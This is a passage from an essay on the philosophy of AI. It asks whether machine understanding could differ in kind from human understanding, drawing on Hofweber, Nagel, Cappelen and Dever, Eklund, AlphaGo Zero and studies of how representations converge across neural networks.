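Intuition can also change. People once found it just as hard to believe that the earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill, and that solid objects are mostly empty space, a comparison that Vlerick and Boudry quote. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, connects the issue with the idea of an extended or assisted mind, in which notebooks, instruments and other people do part of the work of thinking. No physicist could have developed quantum mechanics alone and without writing anything down. But Vlerick and Boudry add that they have refuted only McGinn's argument, and have not shown that human thought has no limits.

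### In principle and in practice

Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, uses sand to illustrate the difference between facts that are too long to state in practice and facts that cannot be stated at all. Earth has about 10²⁴ grains of sand, so stating the distance between every two of them would take roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ measurements, and nobody will ever state the whole fact. Yet each measurement is easy to state, and someone with unlimited time and memory could finish the list. Hofweber would call a fact completely inexpressible only if it could not be stated even with unlimited resources.

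Deutsch's argument concerns what is possible in principle, but people have limited time and memory. Most of us can hold only a few unfamiliar items in mind at once. According to Minsky, this is enough for science because we can treat a whole thought as a single part of another thought, much as a clause fits inside a longer sentence. The word "mortgage" combines a loan, a house, a schedule of payments and the lender's right to the house into one item. Someone who has learned it can think about mortgage rates, and then about how a change in those rates affects an economy.

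The trick works only if the subject can be divided into parts that make sense on their own. Suppose a forecast depended on 40 measurements, each either high or low, and the effect of each one depended on all the others. There would be 2^40 cases, or about a trillion. Reading one per second would take a person about 35,000 years, though a computer could easily store the full table.

If the cases followed no pattern, the computer would not understand them either, and would only have the equivalent of a very large tide table. A person could in principle learn any pattern they did follow, perhaps piece by piece, since connections that one mind can grasp can be at least partly described by another. This is a better argument for Deutsch's conclusion than his remark about the supernatural, because it starts from what understanding is.

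The argument does not guarantee that a pattern will be small enough for a person to grasp. A pattern might consist of ten thousand closely linked pieces, which is far simpler than a trillion separate cases but still too much for anyone to keep track of. A team of people might check every link, yet none of them could use the whole pattern to answer a new question. The machine would then understand something that no person did, even though people could understand each part of it. No one could make up the difference in a lifetime, though whether to call it a difference in kind or a very large difference of degree depends partly on how one uses the words.

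### Whether any fact is beyond expression

Hofweber asks whether there are facts that people could never state or think. He begins with reasons to think there are. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Superior aliens might likewise be able to represent facts that we cannot. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2017) makes a similar comparison with squirrels, whose brains are much smaller than ours, and with imaginary creatures whose brains are the size of a truck. On this reasoning, it would take luck for brains of exactly our size to be big enough for every fact.

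Hofweber nevertheless concludes that no fact is beyond us, and his argument depends on the meaning of the word "every". Often it refers to a collection of things, as in "every shoe in the shop". But related words can work differently. If Fred needs a unicorn, it follows that Fred needs something, although there are no unicorns for "something" to refer to. In this use, "Fred needs something" stands in for a long list: Fred needs an assistant, or a holiday, or a unicorn, and so on. Hofweber thinks that when we speak of facts we use such words in the second way. "Every fact is expressible" is then shorthand for an endless list:

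$$\text{every fact is expressible} \iff \bigwedge_{p}\,(\text{that } p \text{ is expressible})$$

The large symbol means "and", repeated for every sentence p in our own language. The list might begin "that grass is green is expressible, and that snow is white is expressible". Each item is true, because writing it down expresses the fact in question. So every fact is expressible.

The real numbers complicate this view. The sentences of a language can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but mathematicians have proved that no such list can include all the real numbers. So there are too many facts of the form "r is a real number" for each to have its own sentence. Hofweber deals with this by allowing sentences with a blank, such as "x is a real number", in which x can stand for any object, named or not. Being unable to refer to an object then no longer counts as a limit on thought. He finds this reasonable,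 since a creature that can refer to the object could tell us its name for it.

On this account, no aliens could know facts that we cannot express. Hofweber acknowledges that this will be hard to accept for his opponents, who believe that facts exist whether or not anyone talks about them. If they are right, our language may well be able to express only some of those facts. He thinks the choice between these positions is largely an empirical question about how people use words such as "everything".

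Hofweber's list is an odd way to establish that our minds can grasp all of reality. An English speaker in 1600 could have written the same list for the English of the time and concluded that every fact was expressible, even though that English could not state facts about electrons. Hofweber could answer that the speaker could have learned the word "electron", so facts about electrons were always expressible in principle. But the list was supposed to prove the point without any evidence about what people can learn.

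He has since defended the position in a 2023 book, *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, which holds that human minds constrain the totality of facts but do not create the things the facts are about. The abstract of a paper with the same title admits that such a view "seems to be excessively anthropocentric". Eklund (2025), reviewing the book, finds it impressive and notes that its case rests mainly on a linguistic argument.

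Even if Hofweber is right, someone can express a fact without understanding it. Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, imagines that Alice is thinking about one particular fact and nothing else. We can then declare that "Xyzzies" is a sentence that states this fact, whatever it is. Pruss does not conclude that every fact is expressible, because someone might be able to think of a certain fact only together with others, which would leave us no way to single it out. But in the case he describes, someone could say "Xyzzies" truly and have no idea what it was about. Hofweber distinguishes what we cannot express from what we cannot comprehend, and his argument concerns only expression.

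### What the arguments allow, and the race model

None of these arguments counts against differences in input, and they restrict the other ways of differing to different degrees.

| | Method | Concepts | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Allowed | A few unfamiliar ones allowed, a wholly alien set ruled out as unrecognisable | People could never have grounds to assert it |
| Minsky | Basic methods such as planning and setting subgoals shared, details free to differ | Simple ones shared, complicated ones free to differ | Allowed for minds far more advanced than ours |
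| Deutsch | Allowed | Allowed if people can learn them | Ruled out in principle, allowed in practice |
| Hofweber | Allowed | Allowed if people can state the same facts | Facts we cannot state ruled out, facts we cannot understand allowed |

Colle's proposed video network produces forecasts but no sentences, so Davidson would have nothing to translate. He ties concepts to language and would probably say the network has none. A language model that discussed races in English would be a better candidate for having concepts. We could follow it only if it agreed with us about most things, and we could then work out what it meant by an unfamiliar term, as we do when a friend uses "yawl" oddly. Minsky would expect the video network to develop something like the concepts of a horse, a distance and an obstacle, because these are the simplest way to make sense of the pictures. He would expect anything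 strange to appear later, in how the network combined those concepts.

Suppose a machine's forecasts of horse races depended on an unfamiliar pattern of movement in the shoulder. Researchers could name the pattern and truthfully report that a certain horse showed it on Tuesday, but Hofweber's argument guarantees no more than that. They would still have to find out why horses that move this way lose. Hofweber's opponents offer some hope that they could. According to a hypothesis outlined in a work published by Oxford University Press, if people can represent an event, they can also represent its cause, just as adding or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number. On this hypothesis, some facts might still be beyond our grasp, but why a horse lost would not be one of them.

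People who hold that there is only one kind of understanding can therefore share Colle's hope that a network will teach trainers to see something new. They have more reason for confidence than he gives, since they think people can learn anything the network has understood. A trial could support their view if trainers learned to spot the movement and say what would change it. It is harder to see what would count against their view, because if trainers still could not make sense of the pattern after years of practice with slow-motion film, Deutsch could always answer that they needed more time.

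## The view that machine understanding can differ in kind

Some philosophers and computer scientists think machines could understand things without having to do it the way humans do. Some of them hold that human minds cannot grasp certain facts. Others hold that a machine could have categories with no counterpart in any human language, and others only that machines reach the same results as humans by different means. The last claim is much easier to support than the other two, and people sometimes offer evidence for it as though it supported all three.

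### Bats and alien scientists

Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, argued that there may be facts people could never grasp even if the species lasted forever. He chose bats because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, yet most of them perceive the world by sonar, using the echoes of their shrieks to judge the distance, size, shape and texture of things. A person can try to imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects in her mouth at dusk. This tells her what it would be like for her to behave like a bat, but not what it is like for the bat, because she can draw only on human experience to imagine it.

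Nagel argues that people can have good reason to accept that some facts exist without being able to state or understand them. His argument is an answer to the objection that a fact nobody can state is not a fact. He imagines intelligent bats or Martians who can't form any idea of what it is like to be human. They would be wrong to conclude that it isn't like anything in particular, and we know this because we know what it is like. We would make the same mistake if we denied that a bat's experience has a definite character just because we can't describe it. Nagel's conclusion conflicts with Hofweber's claim that every fact is expressible in our language.

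However, Nagel's examples all concern experience. He thinks that a Martian who could not see might still understand lightning and rainbows as physical events, without ever knowing how they look to us. Physics describes these events in terms that don't depend on any one creature's senses, so very different species could share it. Nagel's essay therefore gives some support to the view that there is a single kind of understanding of the physical world.

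It applies to machines only if machines have experiences. Even then, knowing what something is like differs from understanding a subject. A bat presumably knows what sonar is like but understands nothing about acoustics.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher was less confident that different species would share a science. His *Extraterrestrial Science* (1985) treats science as a transaction between nature and an inquirer. Nature may be the same everywhere, but the resulting science also depends on the inquirer's body, senses and society. Intelligent creatures in a dark ocean under ice, for example, would never have watched the planets move, so they would have no reason to ask the question that led to Newton's law of gravitation. They might have an elaborate science of currents and chemical trails, with categories for which we have no words. Rescher concludes that we must presume the science of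 remote aliens to be beyond our intellectual reach, like the science of the remote future.

Rescher's comparison of alien science to future human science weakens his case. An astronomer in 1600 could not have followed a lecture on quantum mechanics, but students now learn the subject in a few years because earlier generations worked out the steps in between. If alien science is out of reach only in this sense, people might learn it given enough time and a good teacher. The ocean dwellers might likewise understand gravitation once they had a reason to think about it. Rescher gives reasons to expect different questions and categories, but he would need a further argument to show that neither side could ever learn the other's.

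### Methods that people cannot follow

Computers have made this a practical question. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, describes the "anthropocentric predicament" of people having to understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities. Philosophers of science had usually treated the human senses as the final authority. An astronomer who doubted a colleague's calculation could repeat it by hand, but nobody can check a large simulation this way. Humphreys thinks the computer is now the better authority in a growing number of fields. He discusses only science that people and computers do together, which he expected to be the norm in the near term.

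Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its results. The process is *essentially* opaque to them if they could never know all of this, given the kind of creature they are. A review of his earlier book, *Extending Ourselves*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two ways opacity arises. A computation may run too fast for people to follow in detail, or no explicit procedure may lead from the inputs to the outputs.

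Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, argues that a neural network's inscrutability need not prevent people from gaining knowledge with it. It compares neural networks with Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running many random trials. For example, a gambler could estimate each horse's chance of winning a race by having a computer simulate the race 100,000 times, with luck varying each time, and count how often each horse won. Physicists have relied on some such simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice.

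But opacity is a relation between a process and the person studying it, so a process can be opaque whether or not it involves any understanding. The gambler cannot follow 100,000 imaginary races, yet she knows why counting the wins gives a good estimate, and the program understands nothing that she doesn't. A neural network is opaque in a more troubling way, because engineers can know every multiplication it performs without knowing why its answer is good. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limitations of the people involved. If he is right, a cleverer observer might find the same process just as opaque, so its opacity would not be evidence that the machine had grasped something too difficult for humans.

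In *Beyond Human* (2021), the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi makes the stronger claim that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, produces abstractions that have no counterpart in human experience. People form the concept of a horse from horses they have met or heard about, whereas a network turns numbers into other numbers, and training keeps whatever combinations reduce its errors. Fazi calls the two ways of abstracting "incommensurable", a term Kuhn applied to rival scientific theories. If she is right, an explanation of a network in human terms would be a new representation made for our benefit, not a translation of what the network does.

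The term "incommensurable" comes from geometry, where it has a weaker meaning than Fazi needs. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Yet the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side, and we can calculate that ratio as precisely as we like. Two things can therefore lack a common measure and still be easy to compare. A difference in origin doesn't guarantee a difference in concepts either. A child born blind learns what a triangle is by touch, while a sighted child learns it mainly by looking, but they can do the same geometry. Researchers have to examine actual networks to find out whether the networks' abstractions match ours.

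### Strange intelligence

Mitchell and Krakauer set out three possibilities for language models. The models may be the wrong sort of thing to understand anything, or they may form concepts much like ours. Or their enormous systems of statistical correlations may serve the same functions as human concepts, or even allow forms of logic that people cannot use. They ask whether, in this third case, it would make sense to speak of "a new, nonhuman form of understanding".

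Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as a talent for compression. People need little data and prefer accounts with few assumptions and clear causes. Ptolemy explained the planets with circles upon circles, Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by a single force. A large network can instead store a huge number of correlations, many of which would mean little to a person. Mitchell and Krakauer mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a system that seems to bring an "alien" intuition to its subject. They expect each approach to suit different problems, much as species suit different environments. Networks would do best where records are plentiful and performance matters most, and people where data is scarce and the causes are clear.

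Superhuman prediction alone does not justify calling this understanding, since a large enough tide table could do the same. Mitchell and Krakauer themselves recall an old complaint that quantum mechanics lets physicists calculate effectively without conceptual understanding. Nobody concludes from this that the equations understand anything. The case for a network's understanding would be stronger if its correlations let it answer what-if questions about situations unlike any in its training data. It would then have captured how parts of the subject depend on one another, even if it stored this in billions of numbers rather than a short law.

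Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as "the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information". The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that anyone could combine results across goals and environments into a single score without making arbitrary choices.

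Suppose a program scores 9 out of 10 at arithmetic and 2 at folding laundry, while a person scores 3 and 9. If both tasks count equally, the person has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If arithmetic counts double, the program does, by about 6.7 to 5. With thousands of tasks, there are many more ways to choose the weights, and many are equally reasonable. Legg and Hutter's rule of giving more weight to simpler environments is one choice among many.

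Psychologists who believe in general intelligence can reply that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that this correlation holds, at best, within one species. A person's IQ score may help predict her other abilities, but a language model with the same score need not have them. Minds can still sometimes be ranked without a single scale. If a machine did at least as well as people at every task and better at some, it would rank higher however the tasks were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this unlikely while machines are built so differently from brains, but this is a prediction that does not follow from their definition.

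Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do in tasks that require intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, measures only outward familiarity in speech. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, but even octopuses have to find food and mates and navigate their surroundings. AI systems did not evolve and got their goals from their makers, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider them the strangest intelligence people have encountered. An early statement of the idea, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), predicts that AI systems will continue to combine "serious deficits and superhuman skills".

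This describes AI systems well, but strangeness as they define it comes in degrees, and the definition doesn't mark the point at which a very strange intelligence becomes one of another kind. Their comparison with flight raises the same difficulty. Flight evolved separately in several groups of animals, whose wings differ in structure and suit different conditions. Someone who thinks there is one kind of understanding can say that birds and bats do the same thing, flying, by different means.

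Chilson and Schwitzgebel also draw a conclusion about how people should treat AI systems. If intelligence gives a being moral standing, a highly intelligent machine could have it without thinking as we do. But intelligence may matter morally only because, in the animals we know, it tends to accompany other things, such as the capacity to feel. A machine with a strange intelligence might be highly intelligent and feel nothing. In a separate draft, *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel asks what would happen if AI systems were persons with full rights but lived very differently from us. Some might be able to divide and merge at will. That would make a rule such as one person, one vote hard to apply, because one person could become a thousand on the morning of an election.

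### Meanings that no human has expressed

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever consider what it would be for an AI to mean something that people have no way to say. They imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system the community's medical records, crime reports, weather and traffic data, and much else. The system identifies a crucial factor and reports some instances of it: a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure.

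The factor might be an undiscovered disease, in which case people would need only a new name for it. But it might not fit any existing category, such as disease or violence, and investigators would then struggle to know even what kind of thing to look for. Cappelen and Dever call this type of meaning alien content.

In this example, people at least know that the system is sorting things by whether they have the factor. In a second example, they eventually lose even that kind of knowledge. An AI that makes maps is free to improve its own methods. It adopts stranger and stranger projections, mixes distances with times and political relations, and uses symbols that mean something only in relation to all the others. Eventually nobody can read its maps or even recognise them as maps. An AI that writes English might have alien content too. Its sentence "Lucie is high risk" could, in principle,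 express a complicated constraint on probabilities instead of a claim about Lucie.

Davidson would object that we could have no grounds for crediting the system with meanings we can't translate. Cappelen and Dever reply that his method of interpretation relies on a speaker's beliefs and desires, which an AI may not have. They also think we might recognise that something is sorting objects intelligently even if none of our categories matches the way it sorts them.

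Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of dealing with alien content. The first, bridging, looks for a human content that corresponds to the alien one. The two contents may be similar, or they may overlap, as when a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. Sometimes a rule connects contents of different types. For example, "Ouch" expresses pain and isn't true or false, while "I am in pain" reports the pain and can be either, but anyone who hears the first can supply the second. Cappelen and Dever write the result as "communication*", with an asterisk, because the two sides never share exactly the same content.

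The other way, integration, is for people to start using the alien content themselves. They could define "gloobish" as "has the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy, but they would learn nothing about the feature. They would do better to make "gloobish" mean the feature itself, as "gold" means a certain metal even when the speaker relies on a jeweller to recognise it. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether people can defer to a machine in this way. Deferring to a jeweller seems to involve respecting her knowledge, and an AI may not know anything.

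Metasemantics is the study of what makes words mean what they do. On one well-known theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. On other theories, meaning depends on speakers' intentions or a community's conventions. An AI may have no intentions and belong to no community, so if its outputs mean anything, different facts may fix their meaning. Cappelen and Dever call this alien metasemantics. They speculate that what the language model GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend partly on how Common Crawl, an archive of web pages used in its training, extracts and stores text. Alien metasemantics is independent of alien meanings, because an AI could acquire ordinary meanings in an alien way.

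The idea that different facts could fix meaning in machines would be empty if any fact could do so. Someone could claim that a rock is saying that it's snowing because the positions of its quartz crystals determine what it says. Cappelen and Dever answer with a comparison. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so people without money or banks could have one if their bartering slowed down, but not just because they all needed haircuts. Likewise, facts can fix the meanings of outputs only if they explain how the outputs do what meanings do, such as allowing others to assess a speaker's actions. An AI designed to guide an economy does not act as people do, but we can still assess how well it guides the economy. Facts that help explain its successes and failures are therefore better candidates for fixing meaning than the positions of quartz crystals.

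Cappelen and Dever say their paper mainly tries to show that alien content is possible. All their cases except GPT-3 are imaginary, and they don't claim that GPT-3 has alien content. They expect people to find ways of communicating with systems that do. If people fully integrated an alien concept with their own concepts, it would become a human concept, and the difference between person and machine would have been a temporary difference in vocabulary.

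### Alien structure

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, thinks the factor behind the shorter lives is not alien enough. He compares it with "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. The word is bizarre, and similar words might be too complicated for people to learn in practice. But "this emerald is grue" has the same structure as "this emerald is green", since both sentences attribute a property to an object.

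Eklund reserves the word "alien" for languages with a different structure from ours. Their sentences might not consist of names, predicates or any other part of speech that we have, or they might describe the world without being true or false. *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, a short popular essay by Eklund, gives a mild example from a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a language without nouns, in which "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". This language presents the world as made of processes, not things, but English speakers can still recognise its verbs. Alien structure, if there is any, would be structure in the world that only a language without such familiar categories could properly present.

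A language can look more alien than it is. A sentence made of two names, "Socrates Plato", seems meaningless, but speakers could agree that putting two names together means they name the same person. The reverse is also possible. Eklund discusses Gabe Dupre's argument that deep-learning systems use general learning methods, whereas humans, according to the linguist Noam Chomsky, have an inborn faculty specifically for language. If so, an AI's English sentences might look like ours but have a different underlying structure.

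Eklund calls this speculation and sees many problems with it, including that a general learner could learn the structure that English has. But if Dupre is right about how these systems process language, Eklund sees no reason to assume that a language an AI developed for itself would be structured like ours. He believes alien languages are possible because he has considered and rejected the arguments against them, not because he has an example of one.

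He also doubts that AI adds much to the discussion of what fixes meaning. Philosophers had already imagined Swampman, a creature formed by chance and physically identical to a human. A theory that derives all meaning from evolutionary history would imply that Swampman's thoughts are about nothing, although he seems as thoughtful as anyone. The example shows that a theory may fit humans and fail for other thinkers. It may even show this better than AI does, because a sceptic can say that people attribute meanings to AI systems only for convenience.

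Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that there are no alien languages in Eklund's sense. Suppose angels use the word "flurg" for something that no human language has the structure to present. We can introduce our own word, F, and declare that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund replies that F would not present the thing in the way the angels' word does. Similarly, if we let the letter "A" mean that Socrates is wise, it has the same meaning as the English sentence but no longer shows that there is an object with a property. Richardson answers that it could show this if we agreed that the crossbar of the "A" stands for Socrates and the rest of the letter for wisdom. Likewise, we could declare that F has whatever logical structure matters in the angels' word.

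After all these declarations, people would still have no idea what flurg is. *How to Speak an Alien Language* explains this by distinguishing two ways of understanding a sentence. People understand a sentence indirectly if they know that it has a certain meaning, and directly if hearing it makes them think the thought it expresses. Humans could understand the angels indirectly but perhaps not directly. Richardson therefore proposes to define alien structure in terms of the abilities of minds rather than languages, so that a feature of the world is alien if a mind can represent it only by using abilities that direct understanding of human languages does not require.

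Richardson's definition suits neural networks better than Eklund's, since many networks represent things without using language. But people can form mental images, and understanding English may not require that ability. A feature of the world that people could picture but never put into words would then count as alien. So a machine could grasp alien structure, in Richardson's sense, without going beyond what humans can grasp.

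### Learning without human examples

The arguments so far concern what is possible, but game-playing programs give some evidence about actual machines, because they can learn without copying people. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experts would normally have played closer to the edge. Several commentators thought it was a mistake. One part of the program, trained on human games, estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a person would play there. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

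Move 37 has become the standard example of non-human insight, but the figure of 1 in 10,000 shows only that the move was unusual. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had considered about as unlikely, and it won him the game. Nobody takes this as evidence that Lee has a non-human kind of understanding. Experts could also explain afterwards how move 37 built influence towards the centre of the board.

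AlphaGo had started by learning from human games, so its successor is a better test. David Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). The program began with the rules and random play. Its network took in a position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. The program then searched ahead, using these numbers as a guide, and usually found better moves than the network alone would have chosen. After many games against itself, training adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

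$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here v is the network's forecast of the result and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. For each move a, p is the probability the network gave it and π is the probability the search gave it. The second term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's internal numbers small, but no term rewards playing like a person. The improved network then guided the next round of games.

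After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later preferred some variations of its own. It was slow to learn ladders, zigzag captures that human beginners usually meet in their first lessons. A similar network that the researchers trained to imitate expert players was better at predicting experts' moves but worse at winning. The researchers suggested that AlphaGo Zero might have learned a strategy "qualitatively different" from human play.

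The results support both sides. Minsky could cite the corner sequences as a case of separate minds finding the same ideas. But the late discovery of ladders suggests that the program built up its knowledge in a different order than people do, so an idea that people find simple may not be simple for a network.

Unlike a tide table, AlphaGo Zero could also evaluate each possible move and its likely consequences in a position that had never arisen in any game. But if the rules changed so that players placed two stones per turn, it would need new training, whereas an experienced human could start to reason about the new game at once. KataGo, which also learned mainly by self-play, has the blind spot for rings of stones described earlier. Programs like these seem to grasp many connections within Go, but they have gaps that human experts don't, even where the programs play far better.

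In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and reward, propose extending this approach beyond games, so that AI systems learn mainly by acting in the world and observing the results. They argue that systems that learn only from human data cannot go far beyond what people already know. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect that systems could find more efficient ones, perhaps reasoning in streams of numbers that no person could read.

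They also warn that a system trained to imitate human reasoning will inherit human mistakes. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics.

But it was people who moved from spirits to Newton and then to quantum mechanics, by testing their ideas against the world. The example supports learning from experience, but it shows that understanding can improve, not that it can differ in kind. Go is also unusually well suited to learning from experience, because it has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. A system that learned medicine or politics this way would have to wait for results and decide what counted as success.

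The general objection to this evidence is that reaching a shared conclusion in an unfamiliar way is only a difference of method. If a program reasons in numbers and produces a proof that mathematicians can check line by line, the proof is as much theirs as the program's, however strange the reasoning that led to it.

The objection holds when only the conclusion matters. But methods can also differ in which further questions they help answer, as a tide table and an understanding of the moon's gravity do. If a machine's method let it answer a whole class of what-if questions that people could not, and people could not learn the method or an equivalent, that would be a good reason to say the machine had a different kind of understanding. AlphaGo Zero meets the first condition for some questions about Go. Whether the second is met depends on whether people can learn from such programs. Researchers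 have tested this with chess grandmasters and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess.

### A network that watches races

Like AlphaGo Zero, Colle's proposed video network would work out for itself which cues to use, but it would have far less freedom to learn. AlphaGo Zero could try a doubtful move and see what happened. The video network could only watch races that people had already organised and ridden, so it could not send a horse out with a different jockey to find out whether the jockey made the difference. It would therefore be more likely to pick up correlations than causal connections, unless researchers let it learn from experiments in which they changed one thing at a time.

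Suppose the network nevertheless found a reliable sign of a coming defeat that combined the shoulder, the breathing and the spacing of the strides in a way no trainer had noticed. This sign would be much like the unexplained factor in Cappelen and Dever's example. Researchers could call it "gloobish" and show trainers clips of horses that the network rated high and low on it. In time, the trainers might learn to see what the high-rated horses had in common. If they learned only to read the network's rating, they would have the word without the concept, which Richardson calls indirect understanding.

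Eklund would not see a difference in kind in either case, because "this horse is gloobish" has the same structure as "this horse is lame". The network would have added a strange word to a familiar kind of language. Nagel would point out that neither the network nor the trainers would know what the race was like for the horse.

People who think that machine understanding can differ in kind therefore have to allow that trainers might never learn to see the sign or reason with it, even if it is real and the network correctly forecasts how it would change on softer ground or after a month's rest. Colle does not consider this possibility. In that case, his network would understand something about horses, but it could not teach anyone to look at them differently, as he wanted it to.

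## Whether machines and people arrive at the same concepts and methods

People who think there is only one kind of understanding expect minds that develop separately to arrive at much the same ideas, as Minsky predicted for counting. People who think machine understanding can differ in kind expect at least some machines to sort the world in ways that no person does. Researchers can now test these expectations by measuring which things a trained network treats as alike and, sometimes, by working out the method it uses.

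### Measuring how alike two networks are

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. On this hypothesis, a photograph of a horse and a sentence about it are two shadows of the same animal, so a network trained only on photographs and another trained only on text should come to organise things in the same way as both improve.

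Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge on similar representations because a network that must do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent its data than a network with one task. A larger network is more likely to find the best of these ways, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Minsky relied on a similar preference for simplicity.

A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers. Nobody can compare two networks' lists directly, because the fortieth number in one has nothing to do with the fortieth in the other. Researchers instead compare which things each network places close together. They take photographs with captions, give the photographs to a vision network and the captions to a language model, and find the k nearest neighbours of each item. The score for pair i is the share of neighbours that the two networks have in common:

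$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\, \cap\, N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, is 10. If three of the ten photographs nearest to a picture of a racehorse have captions among the ten nearest to the racehorse's caption, that pair scores 0.3. Researchers average the scores over all pairs. Two networks that always produced the same neighbours would score 1, and two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance on a set of 1,024 pairs.

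Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that the ones that did well on a range of tasks represented pictures in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied more. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision networks. But the highest agreement between the two types was 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two in ten of an item's nearest neighbours in one model were also its nearest neighbours in the other. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

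They also offer a mathematical argument for convergence. Some networks learn to place two things close together if the things occur together more often than chance would predict, a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If red and orange each appear in 10% of pictures, chance would put them together in 1%. If they actually appear together in 4%, that is four times the chance rate, and a network of this type will place them close together. If every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, these rates would be the same in both, so a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the sentences would end up with the same arrangement. Colour comes close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues found that the co-occurrence patterns of colours in pictures and of colour words in text both yield roughly the arrangement that people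 perceive, although a program trained on text has never been shown a colour.

Most subjects are further from the ideal. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can fully describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore expect the amount of information that pictures and text share to limit agreement.

### Agreement on broad categories

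Later researchers have questioned the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size alone can raise some similarity scores. If a network describes each picture with thousands of numbers and there are only about a thousand pictures, its descriptions will somewhat resemble those of an unrelated network. Deeper networks are also more likely to match by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best result. Two networks with 10 layers each allow 100 comparisons, and two with 40 layers allow 1,600.

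To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each photograph was paired with a random caption, and then repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold τ that shuffled data would exceed only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

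The correction turns a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 into 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. It greatly changed the results for measures that compare the whole arrangement at once. On one of these, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When agreement was measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as networks improve, they agree more about which things are neighbours, but not about how far apart things are.

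Even that agreement may be only approximate. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that in a collection of 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car might be matched with another vehicle just because the collection contains nothing closer. In a much larger collection, a vision network can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices no longer match even though both are sensible.

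When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that a vision network and a language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, which was still far above chance. Two vision networks, or two language models, continued to agree well as the collection grew. The overlap between vision and language held steady when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. The two types of network therefore agree about broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

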